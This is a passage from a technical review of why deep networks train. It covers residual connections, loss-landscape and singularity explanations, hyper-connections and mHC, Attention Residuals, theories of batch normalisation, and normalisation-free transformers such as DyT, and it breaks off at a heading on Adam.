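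A slice also shows only two directions out of hundreds of thousands. If the slice is bumpy, so is the full surface, so the roughness of the deep plain networks is real. A smooth slice is less conclusive. The curvature along a random direction reflects the average over all directions, so if most directions curve upwards, they can hide the ones that curve downwards. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, took 10,000 random slices through an artificial saddle of this kind, and only about 0.5% looked like a saddle. They also found that a trained 56-layer residual network appeared to be at a minimum in a random slice but was at a saddle, with curvatures ranging from −16.4 to 5,007.9. The downward curvature was very small compared with the upward curvature, which agrees with Li and colleagues' own check of the smooth regions in their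 plots.

In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) estimated the curvatures of the loss directly instead of using slices. Removing the residual connections increased the total curvature at every depth they tried, but they describe the resulting landscape as only "slightly coarser". The table gives their networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | 20 layers | 32 layers | 38 layers | 56 layers |
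|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual network | 92.01% | 92.05% | 92.37% | 93.59% |
| Without residual connections | 90.66% | 89.80% | 88.92% | 87.38% |
| Without batch normalisation | 87.27% | 66.57% | 53.65% | failed |

At 20 layers, removing batch normalisation made the landscape flatter, reducing its largest curvature from 150 to about 100, but accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. A flatter landscape is therefore not always easier to train on. Li and colleagues' comparison is also weakened because their deeper plain networks needed a learning rate ten times smaller, and a small learning rate can itself lead training to weights where the loss is sharper.

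### Duplicate and inactive units

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, blame a different feature of the landscape. A singularity, in their sense, is a place where some weights no longer have separate effects on the output. In the four-weight network, an overlap singularity occurs when w₁ = w₂. Both hidden units then compute the same value h, so the output is (v₁ + v₂)h. Raising v₁ and lowering v₂ by the same amount doesn't change the output, so the landscape is flat in that direction. An elimination singularity occurs when a unit is always off, so its outgoing weight has no effect. In a linear dependence singularity, one unit's output is a weighted sum of the others'. Earlier work on small networks had found that learning slows down near overlap and elimination singularities.

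A residual connection adds a different entry of the previous layer to each unit's output, so two units with identical weights still have different outputs, and a unit whose weights are all zero still passes on its entry.

Orhan and Pitkow trained fully connected networks with 20 hidden layers on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with more categories, and estimated what share of the curvatures was close to zero. Early in training, plain networks had the largest share and learned most slowly. Residual networks had a smaller share, and networks with additional skip connections from all earlier layers had the smallest and learned fastest. The networks with skip connections also had more directions that curved downwards than plain networks did, so their landscapes were less convex by this measure. Orhan and Pitkow also trained 100 plain networks that differed only in their random starting weights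 and the order of the data. The ten worst were closer to all three kinds of singularity than the ten best.

Those results are correlations, but Orhan and Pitkow also tried to remove singularities without residual connections. They gave each unit in a 30-layer plain network its own random target for its bias and penalised departures from it, which keeps the units different from one another. Training accuracy improved, even though the initial gradients vanished just as they did in the ordinary plain network. Pulling every bias towards zero did not improve accuracy. These results are good evidence that something besides gradient size matters. The network with random targets still did worse than a residual one, but adding a layer of batch normalisation brought it close.

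Orhan and Pitkow tested whether residual connections merely provide a better starting point, as they do in linear networks. They subtracted the identity from the initial weight matrices of a residual network, which was meant to cancel the connections at the start. Accuracy fell only slightly, and they concluded that explanations based on linear networks, including Hardt and Ma's, are incomplete. The test is weaker than it looks because each branch in their network ended in a ReLU, so its output could never be negative and could not cancel the positive signal on the skip path. They also report that the gradients at the start did not decay quickly.

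If singularities are the problem, the skip path need not be the identity. Orhan and Pitkow replaced it with fixed random orthogonal matrices, which also keep the units distinct, and these worked slightly better than the identity. Less orthogonal matrices did worse, even when chosen so that gradients did not vanish. But these matrices also pass some directions more strongly than others, so a loss of gradient rank could also explain why they did worse.

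Orhan and Pitkow regard singularities as only part of the explanation. Their experiments used fully connected networks, whereas convolutional layers share weights in a way that leaves fewer interchangeable units. *Beyond Skip Connection* (2024) applies the idea to deep convolutional networks, adding a module that combines pooling, a convolution and a skip connection. The module moderately reduced the signs of elimination singularities, and the skip connection was its most important part. Because the module changes several things at once, its success supports the singularity explanation only indirectly.

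## Removing or redesigning residual connections

In most of the explanations so far, residual connections help because they provide a particular property, such as a gradient that keeps its rank, short paths or a smoother loss surface. If researchers can give a network the same property without residual connections and it trains equally well, that is good evidence for the explanation. Researchers can also redesign the connections, because a change that breaks training, or unexpectedly doesn't, helps identify which property matters.

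### Plain networks that do train

In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers, without residual connections or normalisation layers, by choosing the starting weights carefully. A convolutional filter normally combines each pixel with its neighbours. They initially set the weights on the neighbours to zero and used an orthogonal matrix in the centre, so the layers at first did not mix pixels. With tanh activations, which are nearly linear for small inputs, this brought the networks close to dynamical isometry, in which the Jacobian stretches every direction about equally.

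A good gradient at the start made it possible to train very deep plain networks with gradient descent. But their accuracy stayed well below that of residual networks, and the extra layers did little to raise it.

ReLU networks have a further problem. Suppose two unrelated inputs pass through a very wide plain network with random weights, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between their representations. The next ReLU layer changes ρ to

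ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

Two inputs that start at right angles (ρ = 0) have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and about 0.99 after fifty. At that depth the network gives nearly the same output for every image, which makes it very hard to train.

James Martens and colleagues introduced deep kernel shaping in 2021 to prevent this convergence. It shifts and rescales the activation functions by amounts calculated from the network's structure. In 2022 Guodong Zhang and colleagues introduced tailored rectifiers, a version of the method for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope instead of replacing them with zero. They chose the slope based on the network's depth, so that deeper networks had an activation function closer to a straight line.

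It is debatable whether these networks are really free of skip connections. For any slope s between 0 and 1, the leaky ReLU is equal to

½(1 + s)z + ½(1 − s)|z|

With s = 0.9, this is 0.95z + 0.05|z|. The linear term carries most of the signal and the nonlinear term adds a small correction, as in a residual block with a weak branch. The success of tailored rectifiers is therefore good evidence that a deep network should start out nearly linear, but weaker evidence that it can do without anything resembling a skip. De and Smith's weakened branches and the "looks linear" initialisation also make a network start out nearly linear.

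Martens's plain networks matched the training speed of residual networks on ImageNet only with K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss and uses it to adjust each step. They also overfitted more than residual networks. Zhang's networks reduced the overfitting and came close to the accuracy of residual networks of the same width and depth, but they too did best with K-FAC. Plain networks trained with ordinary gradient descent still lagged behind residual networks.

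The need for K-FAC is hard to explain by initialisation alone. Kernel shaping gives a plain network well-behaved signals and gradients at the start of training, yet simple gradient steps still make slower progress than in a residual network. Residual connections seem to keep helping later in training. This result fits the 2015 hypothesis of Kaiming He and colleagues fairly well, because they described it as preconditioning and K-FAC is a preconditioner in the strict sense.

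Transformers are harder to train without residual connections because attention averages tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 0, and each new value is 0.6 times the token's own value plus 0.4 times the other's. The new values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.2. After five such layers it is about 0.0003. In 2023 Bobby He and colleagues kept the tokens' values distinct by making each token attend mostly to itself at the start of training. Their transformers without residual connections could match standard ones, but only after several times as many training steps.

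### Weakening the branches as depth grows

A milder intervention keeps the residual connections and multiplies every branch by a factor β that depends on the number of blocks L:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + β f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Theorists have mostly studied two choices, β = 1/√L and β = 1/L. The better choice depends on how the outputs of the branches add up. Suppose each of 100 branches outputs 1 or −1. If the signs are random, most of the outputs cancel and the total is typically about 10 in magnitude, but if the signs all agree, it is 100.

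| Factor β | Total with random signs | Total when all signs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 100 |
| 1/√L = 0.1 | about 1 | 10 |
| 1/L = 0.01 | about 0.1 | 1 |

At initialisation the branches are unrelated, so the factor 1/√L keeps their total the same size at any depth. As L grows, the running sum resembles a random walk with smaller and smaller steps, which can be described by a stochastic differential equation. With 1/L, the total of the random contributions shrinks towards zero, so a very deep network starts out close to the identity. Training must then correlate the branches before the network can compute anything else. If neighbouring blocks also have similar weights, the limit is the ordinary differential equation of the continuous-depth view.

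Training tends to push many branches in related directions, and this favours 1/L. Suppose each branch multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1, and training adds δ to every weight. If we ignore the growth of the running sum, the total contribution of the branches changes by

Lβ(2δ + δ²)

With β = 1/√L and 100 blocks, Lβ is 10, so δ has to be about 0.1 for the total to change by a moderate amount. The first term is then 2 and the second is 0.1. With 10,000 blocks, δ has to be about 0.01, and the second term falls to 0.01. The second term comes from the two weights multiplying each other, so as depth grows, each branch learns only as a linear function of its weights. With β = 1/L, Lβ is always 1, so δ can be 1 at any depth and the two terms stay at 2 and 1.

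Nolan Dey and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025 and recommended 1/L for transformers, with matching adjustments to the optimiser. They tested whether a learning rate tuned on a shallow model also works for a deeper one, which would save developers from having to tune large models. The best learning rate stayed roughly constant across depths with 1/L but shifted with 1/√L.

This counted against the 1/√L factor, which has a lot of theory behind it. Everett lists analyses that had arrived at 1/√L with quite different goals: keeping gradients stable, preventing attention from making tokens alike, and finding hyperparameters that transfer across depth. Everett's own results on gradient rank also favour it. All of these arguments may be correct about the start of training, and 1/√L may still be the wrong choice for the rest of it.

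Developers have followed neither recommendation. Everett lists frontier models that leave β at 1, including ones from the Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma, Qwen and Kimi families. But Pre-Norm already weakens later branches, and developers can also weaken branches without changing β. In a ReLU branch with two weight matrices, halving the starting weights in both has the same effect at initialisation as setting β to a quarter. A β of 1 is therefore poor evidence that the branches are strong in practice.

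### Hyper-connections

The next group of interventions gives a network several residual streams. Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections in 2024. The network carries n streams side by side, usually four, and each layer uses three sets of learned numbers. Read weights r combine the streams into one input for the layer, write weights w distribute the layer's output among the streams, and a mixing matrix H moves information between the streams:

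new streams = H × old streams + w × f(r × old streams)

For example, suppose two streams hold the numbers 3 and 1. If both read weights are 0.5, the layer receives 2. If it outputs 0.4 and the write weights are 1 and 0.5, it contributes 0.4 to the first stream and 0.2 to the second. A mixing matrix with the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) turns the old streams into 2.8 and 1.2, and adding the layer's contributions gives new streams of 3.2 and 1.4. With one stream and all the weights equal to 1, the formula reduces to an ordinary residual block.

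In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek tried hyper-connections on a language model with 27 billion weights. At around step 12,000, the loss suddenly rose and the gradient became unstable. To find the cause, they multiplied together the mixing matrices of successive layers and measured the most that the product could amplify a signal. This reached about 3,000, compared with exactly 1 for ordinary residual connections.

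Small errors can build up to this. A mixing matrix with the rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) turns the streams (1, 1) into (1.2, 1.2), and 44 such matrices in a row amplify them by a factor of about 3,000. Kaiming He and colleagues used the same arithmetic in 2016 to argue against scaled shortcuts, with a number λ in place of the matrix.

### Mixing that cannot amplify

Xie and colleagues kept the mixing but restricted the matrix. In their manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, no entry of H is negative, and every row and every column sums to 1. Mathematicians call such a matrix doubly stochastic. With two streams, it always has the form

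H = [ a, 1 − a ; 1 − a, a ], with a between 0 and 1

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Applied to streams x₁ and x₂, this matrix gives

x₁′ = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂
x₂′ = (1 − a) x₁ + a x₂

Adding these equations shows that the sum x₁ + x₂ stays the same. Subtracting them shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ is multiplied by 2a − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The squared length of the pair, x₁² + x₂², equals half the squared sum plus half the squared difference, so it cannot grow. The product of two such matrices has the same form, so this holds for any number of layers. Backpropagation uses the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, which is also doubly stochastic, so mixing cannot make the gradient explode either.

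The network makes every entry of a learned matrix positive by taking its exponential. It then divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum, and repeats these divisions 20 times. The resulting matrix is only approximately doubly stochastic. Across the whole 27-billion-weight model, the largest amplification was about 1.6.

Training became stable, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections. The table gives scores on MMLU and three more of the eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used. BBH and DROP test reasoning, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

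| Connections | BBH | DROP | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 43.8 | 47.0 | 46.7 | 59.0 |
| Hyper-connections | 48.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 63.0 |
| mHC | 51.0 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement came with the original hyper-connections, despite their instability. Preventing amplification added a smaller improvement at this size, but it may matter more in larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, that both use mHC. It reports that the unconstrained version often became numerically unstable when many layers were stacked.

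The constraint in mHC covers only the mixing. A write weight can be as large as 2, so a layer can still add up to twice its output to a stream. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a 314-billion-weight model from Motif Technologies, describes extreme values that built up from layer to layer even with constrained mixing. The developers blamed write weights above 1 and gradually lowered the maximum from 2 to 1 during training. Unless training compensates, this also halves a typical write weight, so the remedy again weakened the branches relative to the skip path.

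### How much the mixing matters

A doubly stochastic matrix prevents amplification, but it can make the streams too similar. With a = 0.9, each layer reduces the difference between two streams by a fifth. If the branches added nothing new, a difference of 2 would shrink to about 0.0001 over 44 layers. The gradient would then lose rank, as it does in plain networks. A network avoids this if its mixing matrices stay close to the identity.

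In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, which has 43 layers. The mixing matrices in the second half of the network were almost the identity. The four streams started as copies of each other but became quite distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40. A typical layer used only about two streams, and the dominant stream changed with depth.

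Zhao and colleagues then replaced some of the matrices with the identity, without retraining. Replacing those in the second half of the model raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by only 1.9%, but replacing those in the first half raised it by 41%. When they replaced each early matrix with its own average over many tokens, perplexity rose by just 0.2%. Performance thus appears to depend on a particular mixing pattern at each early layer, but very little on adjusting that pattern from token to token.

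As with deleting blocks, though, a trained model may depend on early mixing only because mixing was present during training. Testing whether mixing is necessary requires training models without it.

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models of 15 billion weights. The score is an average over five benchmarks. "Fixed" means each layer reads the plain average of the four streams and writes its whole output to each of them.

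| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stream (ordinary residual) | none | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | none | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Learned | unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Fixed | doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |

Removing the mixing from mHC made almost no difference. With 30 billion weights, mHC had a loss of 1.561 with or without the mixing, against 1.579 for an ordinary residual model. The gaps between the better designs are too small to rank them with confidence, but all of them clearly beat the ordinary residual connection.

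Xie and colleagues had concluded that mixing was the most valuable part of hyper-connections, because adding unconstrained mixing alone accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss. The two results are compatible because Xie and colleagues added learned read and write weights only on top of mixing, so their comparison couldn't show whether the weights work equally well without it.

Some algebra explains why fixed weights with doubly stochastic mixing did no better than a single stream. Every layer reads the average of the streams and adds its output equally to all of them. Mixing leaves the average unchanged because each column of the mixing matrix sums to 1. The average then follows the ordinary rule y = x + f(x), so the four streams are equivalent to one. Unconstrained mixing can change the average, and learned weights let a layer read something other than the average, so neither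 has this limit.

Zhang and colleagues also stress-tested models of 230 billion weights by raising the learning rate tenfold. The gradient in the mHC model spiked to about 1.9 million, while the model without mixing stayed stable. Ten years after He and colleagues compared shortcuts on CIFAR-10, an unmodified identity path was again the most robust choice. The theoretical guarantee for mHC still holds, but it applies only to the exact mixing matrices. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, also from 2026, points out that errors in approximating the constraint can accumulate across layers.

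### Layers that cannot see their neighbours' outputs

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on whether residual networks behave like ensembles. Hyper-connections slow training mostly because the widened stream has to be moved in and out of memory. mHC adds less than 1% to the arithmetic but between 7% and 27% to the training time. To save time, Zhang and colleagues designed SimpleHC, which puts the layers in groups of four, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. Each group reads the widened stream once and writes to it once. Within a group, a small correction passes each layer's output to the layers after it. SimpleHC matched the loss of mHC and added 2.4% to the training time of the widest model they tested.

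They also trained a version without the corrections. Each layer still contributed its output to the streams at the end of its group, but the other layers in the group couldn't use it. The loss rose from 1.660 to 1.705, worse than with ordinary residual connections, and the average score fell from 55.0 to 47.9.

The result suggests that layers build on one another over short distances. If they mostly made separate contributions, as in an ensemble, hiding a few neighbouring outputs should have done little harm. This doesn't contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found that later layers in a Llama model act largely independently. The change affected every group in the network, and the damage may have come mainly from the early ones. Separating a feed-forward layer from the attention layer just before it may also be especially harmful. Still, the model was trained with the change in place and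 could adapt to it, so the result is stronger evidence than the effect of deleting layers after training.

### Choosing among earlier layers

Hyper-connections without mixing have a simple interpretation. If layer k writes with the weights w_k and a later layer j reads with the weights r_j, the output of layer k reaches layer j multiplied by

r_j · w_k

If a layer writes its output to two streams with weights (1, 0), a later layer that reads with weights (0.5, 0.5) receives half of that output, and one that reads with (0, 1) receives none. An ordinary residual stream fixes all these multipliers at 1. Multiple streams thus seem to help by letting each layer receive different amounts of earlier layers' outputs.

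Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, make this choice explicit. Their method stores the outputs of earlier layers, and each layer forms its input as a weighted average of them:

input to layer l = Σ α_i v_i

Here v_i is the output of layer i, and v₀ is the token's embedding. Each layer has a learned list of numbers, called its query, and scores every stored output by comparing it with the query. The weight α_i is the exponential of score i divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If three outputs have scores 0, 0 and 0.69, their weights are about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Because the weights sum to 1, a layer's input cannot keep growing with depth as a Pre-Norm stream does.

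Like the scaled shortcuts that failed in 2016, the method has no path that passes the input unchanged from block to block. Those shortcuts failed because a signal had to pass through every one of them, so their factors multiplied. In this method, a stored output reaches any later layer directly, with a single weight. The identity path may therefore matter mainly because it avoids long products of numbers other than 1.

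Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues also developed a block version, which adds up outputs as usual within each group of layers and applies the weighted average only between groups. They used it to train a model with 48 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. Outputs and gradients became more even in size across layers, and the model improved on every task they evaluated. In his explainer *Attention Residuals*, Sebastian Raschka calls the gains consistent but modest and puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses the block version with groups of eight layers.

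*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) treats all these designs as ways of storing information at one layer and retrieving it at another. Attention Residuals keep a growing list of outputs, while mHC keeps a fixed number of streams. The paper's own design keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a memory matrix of fixed size. Each layer updates the matrix so that it can reconstruct earlier outputs as accurately as possible. This design had lower perplexity than ordinary Pre-Norm, mHC and Attention Residuals at both 400 million and 1.5 billion weights, though frontier models are much larger.

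A few redesigns have goals unrelated to depth. *Gradient Residual Connections* (Pan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) blends the skip path with the slopes of the block's outputs. This helped networks learn functions that change rapidly, such as a high-frequency sine wave, but made little difference to ordinary image classification.

All of these redesigns start from a network that ordinary residual connections can already train. An improvement over that network shows that a fixed sum is not the best way to combine layers, but it is little help in explaining why the sum made deep networks trainable. We can learn more about that from failures and from plain networks that train without residual connections. The table compares the main interventions with the three families of explanation.

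| Intervention | Preserving gradients | Short paths | Shape of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks with careful initialisation or activation functions | Supports: good starting gradients make great depth trainable | Weakens: there are no skip paths, though nearly linear layers act somewhat like them | Leaves untouched |
| Plain networks that need K-FAC to keep up | Weakens the claim that starting gradients are enough | Leaves untouched | Supports: correcting for curvature closes much of the gap |
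| Branches multiplied by 1/√L or 1/L | Supports, but cannot separate gradient size from rank | Supports weakly: networks train well when short paths dominate | Leaves untouched |
| Unconstrained mixing in hyper-connections | Supports: repeated amplification accompanies unstable training | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
| Mixing constrained or removed | Supports: stability improves when amplification stops | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
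| Neighbouring layers hidden from one another | Leaves untouched | Weakens the ensemble view: layers depend on nearby outputs | Leaves untouched |
| Attention Residuals | Supports direct routes, and weakens the case for an exact identity path | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |

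## Normalisation, Adam and other techniques explained late

Developers adopted residual connections and several other standard techniques long before anyone had a good explanation of them. Normalisation layers and the optimiser Adam are as common as residual connections, and researchers have argued about both for years. Experiments have refuted the original explanation of batch normalisation, while Adam's success has several partial explanations. The engineer who popularised today's gated activation units declined to explain them.

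### How batch normalisation works

Training usually computes each gradient step from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training examples. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed adjusting each unit's values across the mini-batch. If a unit produces the values x₁, …, x_m for the m examples, then batch normalisation computes

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)
yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the m values, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which allow it to restore the original scale if that works better.

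Suppose four examples give a unit the values 1, 1, 5 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the last value changes from 5 to 13, the mean rises to 5 and the third example's normalised value drops from 1 to 0, although its own value is still 5. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on which other images are in the batch. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead.

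Backpropagation has to include the normalisation. If a unit adds a bias b and the next step subtracts the mean, raising b does not change the output, because the mean rises by the same amount. A gradient computed with the mean held fixed will keep increasing b without lowering the loss. Ioffe and Szegedy saw their model diverge in early experiments that computed the normalisation outside the gradient step.

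The full method matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in a fourteenth of the training steps, and an ensemble of networks that used it reached a top-5 error of 4.8% on ImageNet.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speed-up from batch normalisation to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, and the distribution of those outputs changes whenever the earlier weights change. The layer must keep readjusting, which should slow training. Fixing the mean and variance of its inputs removes part of the change. This explanation is intuitive and became the standard one, but the speed-up alone could not confirm it.

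### The test with shifting noise

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with it, and with it plus random noise after every batch normalisation layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and non-unit variance, both of which changed at every step, so each unit's output distribution kept shifting.

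The noisy network had less stable distributions than the network without batch normalisation, but it trained far better than that network and almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation. If unstable distributions were what slowed training, the noise should have removed most of the benefit of batch normalisation.

The same noise prevented the network without batch normalisation from training at all. Batch normalisation evidently helps a network tolerate shifting inputs, perhaps because the next normalisation layer removes much of the shift. This differs from the original claim that ordinary training produces enough shift to be harmful.

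Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift by how much a layer's gradient changes when all the earlier layers are updated. In a 25-layer linear network, batch normalisation increased the shift it was supposed to reduce. The gradient hardly changed without batch normalisation, but with it the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated. The network still trained much better with batch normalisation.

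### The smoothness explanation and its critics

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss landscape smoother, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. Part of their argument follows from the formula. Adding the same amount to all of a unit's values in the batch has no effect after normalisation, and neither does stretching them away from their mean. The loss is therefore flat in those two directions. If g is the list of slopes with respect to the unit's outputs after normalisation, when γ = σ, the squared size of the gradient before normalisation is

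‖g‖² − (Σgᵢ)²/m − (Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²/m

Suppose g = (1, 2, 3, 6) for the batch with normalised values −1, −1, 1 and 1. Then ‖g‖² is 50, and the two subtracted terms are 36 and 9, which leaves 5. If γ and σ differ, the result is multiplied by γ²/σ², so a unit whose values vary a lot has an even smaller gradient.

The group also measured how much the gradient changed as they moved along it. Early in training, the change was nearly a hundred times smaller with batch normalisation. Other ways of rescaling the values, such as dividing by their average absolute size, worked about as well and smoothed the landscape similarly. Yet they made the distributions shift more than in a network with no normalisation. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the success of batch normalisation might be "somewhat serendipitous".

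Yao and colleagues soon challenged this account too. They had found that removing batch normalisation made a 20-layer residual network's landscape flatter, and they pointed out that the theory covers one layer at a time and leaves out how layers interact. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) gave a counterexample to the further claim that batch normalisation places the starting weights closer to a good solution.

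The most serious objection comes from *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). If the loss along one direction is ½λw², where λ is the sharpness, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In experiments that used the whole training set for every step, sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there, with or without batch normalisation. Along the path training took, the landscape was therefore no smoother with batch normalisation than without it.

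Santurkar and colleagues' own graph is consistent with this. At a learning rate of 0.1, their measure of smoothness was about 20 for both networks, which is 2/0.1. They found their clearest contrast, in a deep linear network, by measuring the gradient over a distance 30 times longer than a training step. At the length of an actual step, the difference disappeared. A weaker version of the explanation may still hold, because a landscape that is smoother at long distances could allow a larger learning rate. But the networks with batch normalisation also trained faster at the same learning rate, and smoothness along the path can't explain that.

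### Stable layers, unstable networks

Looking at one layer at a time can be misleading. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that a deep network with batch normalisation can be exponentially sensitive to its input, even if it has no activation functions and its weight matrices only rotate the signal.

A layer with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose the units have nearly identical values across the batch, and the weight matrix rotates the pair by 30 degrees. The new units are roughly 1.37 and 0.37 times the shared pattern. Normalising both to the same length enlarges whatever distinguishes the smaller one, and the difference between the two units doubles. Units that initially differ by one part in a billion differ completely after about 30 layers, although exactly equal units would stay equal. Two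 almost identical inputs can therefore produce very different outputs.

The theorem concerns the worst case, with weights chosen to cause the problem, so it doesn't mean that trained networks are this unstable. But it led to the prediction that noise adding new patterns to an image should do more harm than equally strong noise made from patterns already in the image. Soleymani and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images.

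*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that normalisation makes a network exponentially less sensitive. The results differ because that paper assumes inputs with a large variance, so the layer divides by a large number, which shrinks the slope. In the two-unit example, the layer divides by a small number, which magnifies the slope. Measurement is needed to determine which effect is larger in a trained network.

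Another explanation starts from the weights. If we multiply all the weights feeding a unit by ten, batch normalisation cancels the change, so only the weights' direction affects the output. The gradient becomes ten times smaller, and because the weights are also ten times as long, a gradient step turns their direction only a hundredth as far. Each step is at right angles to the weights, so training gradually lengthens them. This lowers the effective learning rate automatically, which makes a poor choice of learning rate less harmful. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the method's speed to this separation of length from direction, with proofs for some simple problems. It also cites experiments in which weight normalisation, which separates the two without using batch statistics, speeds up training similarly.

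De and Smith found that batch normalisation also weakens residual branches. These effects can occur together, and no experiment has yet shown how much each contributes in an ordinary network.

### Transformers without normalisation layers

Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers for each token separately and so doesn't depend on the batch, or the simpler RMSNorm. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed these layers altogether. They had plotted the outputs of trained layer normalisation layers against their inputs and noticed that the points often formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay on its nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the few extreme ones. They replaced each normalisation layer with a fixed curve of that shape, called Dynamic Tanh or DyT:

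DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number per layer. The function treats every value separately and computes no means or variances.

The replacement worked at a realistic scale. Zhu and colleagues trained language models with the Llama design on 200 billion tokens. At 7 billion weights, the final loss was 1.60 with DyT and 1.59 with RMSNorm. At 70 billion, it was 1.45 with both. The two methods also had identical average scores on 15 tasks at every model size.

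Removing parts of DyT showed that the tanh matters more than the multiplication by α. Without the tanh, a vision transformer reached 61% accuracy on ImageNet and then diverged. Without α, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.1%. During training, α closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. DyT thus learns to do some of what normalisation does, but more slowly and with one scale for all tokens.

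De and Smith's method of weakening the residual branches was nearly enough to replace batch normalisation in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In the same vision transformer, it reached only 74.1%, against 82.3% for layer normalisation and 82.8% for DyT with a tuned learning rate. Zhu and colleagues, however, had trouble using DyT in place of batch normalisation in classic residual networks. Normalisation layers may serve different functions in convolutional networks and transformers, in which case one explanation will not cover both.

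Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested many other curves. The curve had to be roughly centred on zero and limit large values, and it worked best if it responded to small inputs and never switched between rising and falling. Its exact shape mattered less. Cutting off values below −1 and above 1 gave 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as layer normalisation, while a straight line with no cut-off failed to train. The best curve, which they named Derf, is based on the error function from statistics and reached 82.8%.

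Derf and DyT had a higher training loss than normalisation in all ten models Chen and colleagues compared, yet Derf usually did better on new data. The researchers suggest that a fixed curve adapts less closely to the training data, which reduces overfitting. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found evidence for this by varying the amount of data. In a language model with 64 million weights, DyT lowered the loss on held-back text by 27.3% after training on 1 million tokens, but raised it by 18.8% after training on 118 million. The curve flattened 49% of the values in the small-data case and 23% in the large-data case. This flattening seems to help when a model would otherwise memorise its data and hurt when data is plentiful. Verma's runs were short, with fewer than two tokens per weight, so they don't contradict Zhu and colleagues' results with much more training.

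DyT also needs more careful tuning. Zhu and colleagues found that wider language models required smaller starting values of α, and Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, offers a reason. Because the residual stream of a Pre-Norm transformer grows with depth, the squared slope of layer normalisation falls as 1/b after b blocks with random weights. With tanh, only values near zero still have an appreciable slope, and their share falls more slowly, as 1/√b. Going through a block therefore multiplies the average squared gradient by roughly

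1 + c/b with layer normalisation
1 + c/√b with a tanh-like curve

where c depends on the initial weights. With c = 0.5, the gradient's average square grows by a factor of about 11 over 100 blocks in the first case and about 6,000 in the second. Alekseev compared the full theory with measurements in a 128-block vision transformer, and its predictions were typically within 25% in the middle and deep blocks. This is unusually precise for an explanation in this field, but it covers the gradient only at initialisation.

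These results show that normalisation is not essential. They also suggest that much of its benefit in transformers comes from controlling extreme values, which was not part of the original argument for batch normalisation.

### Adam and its faulty proof

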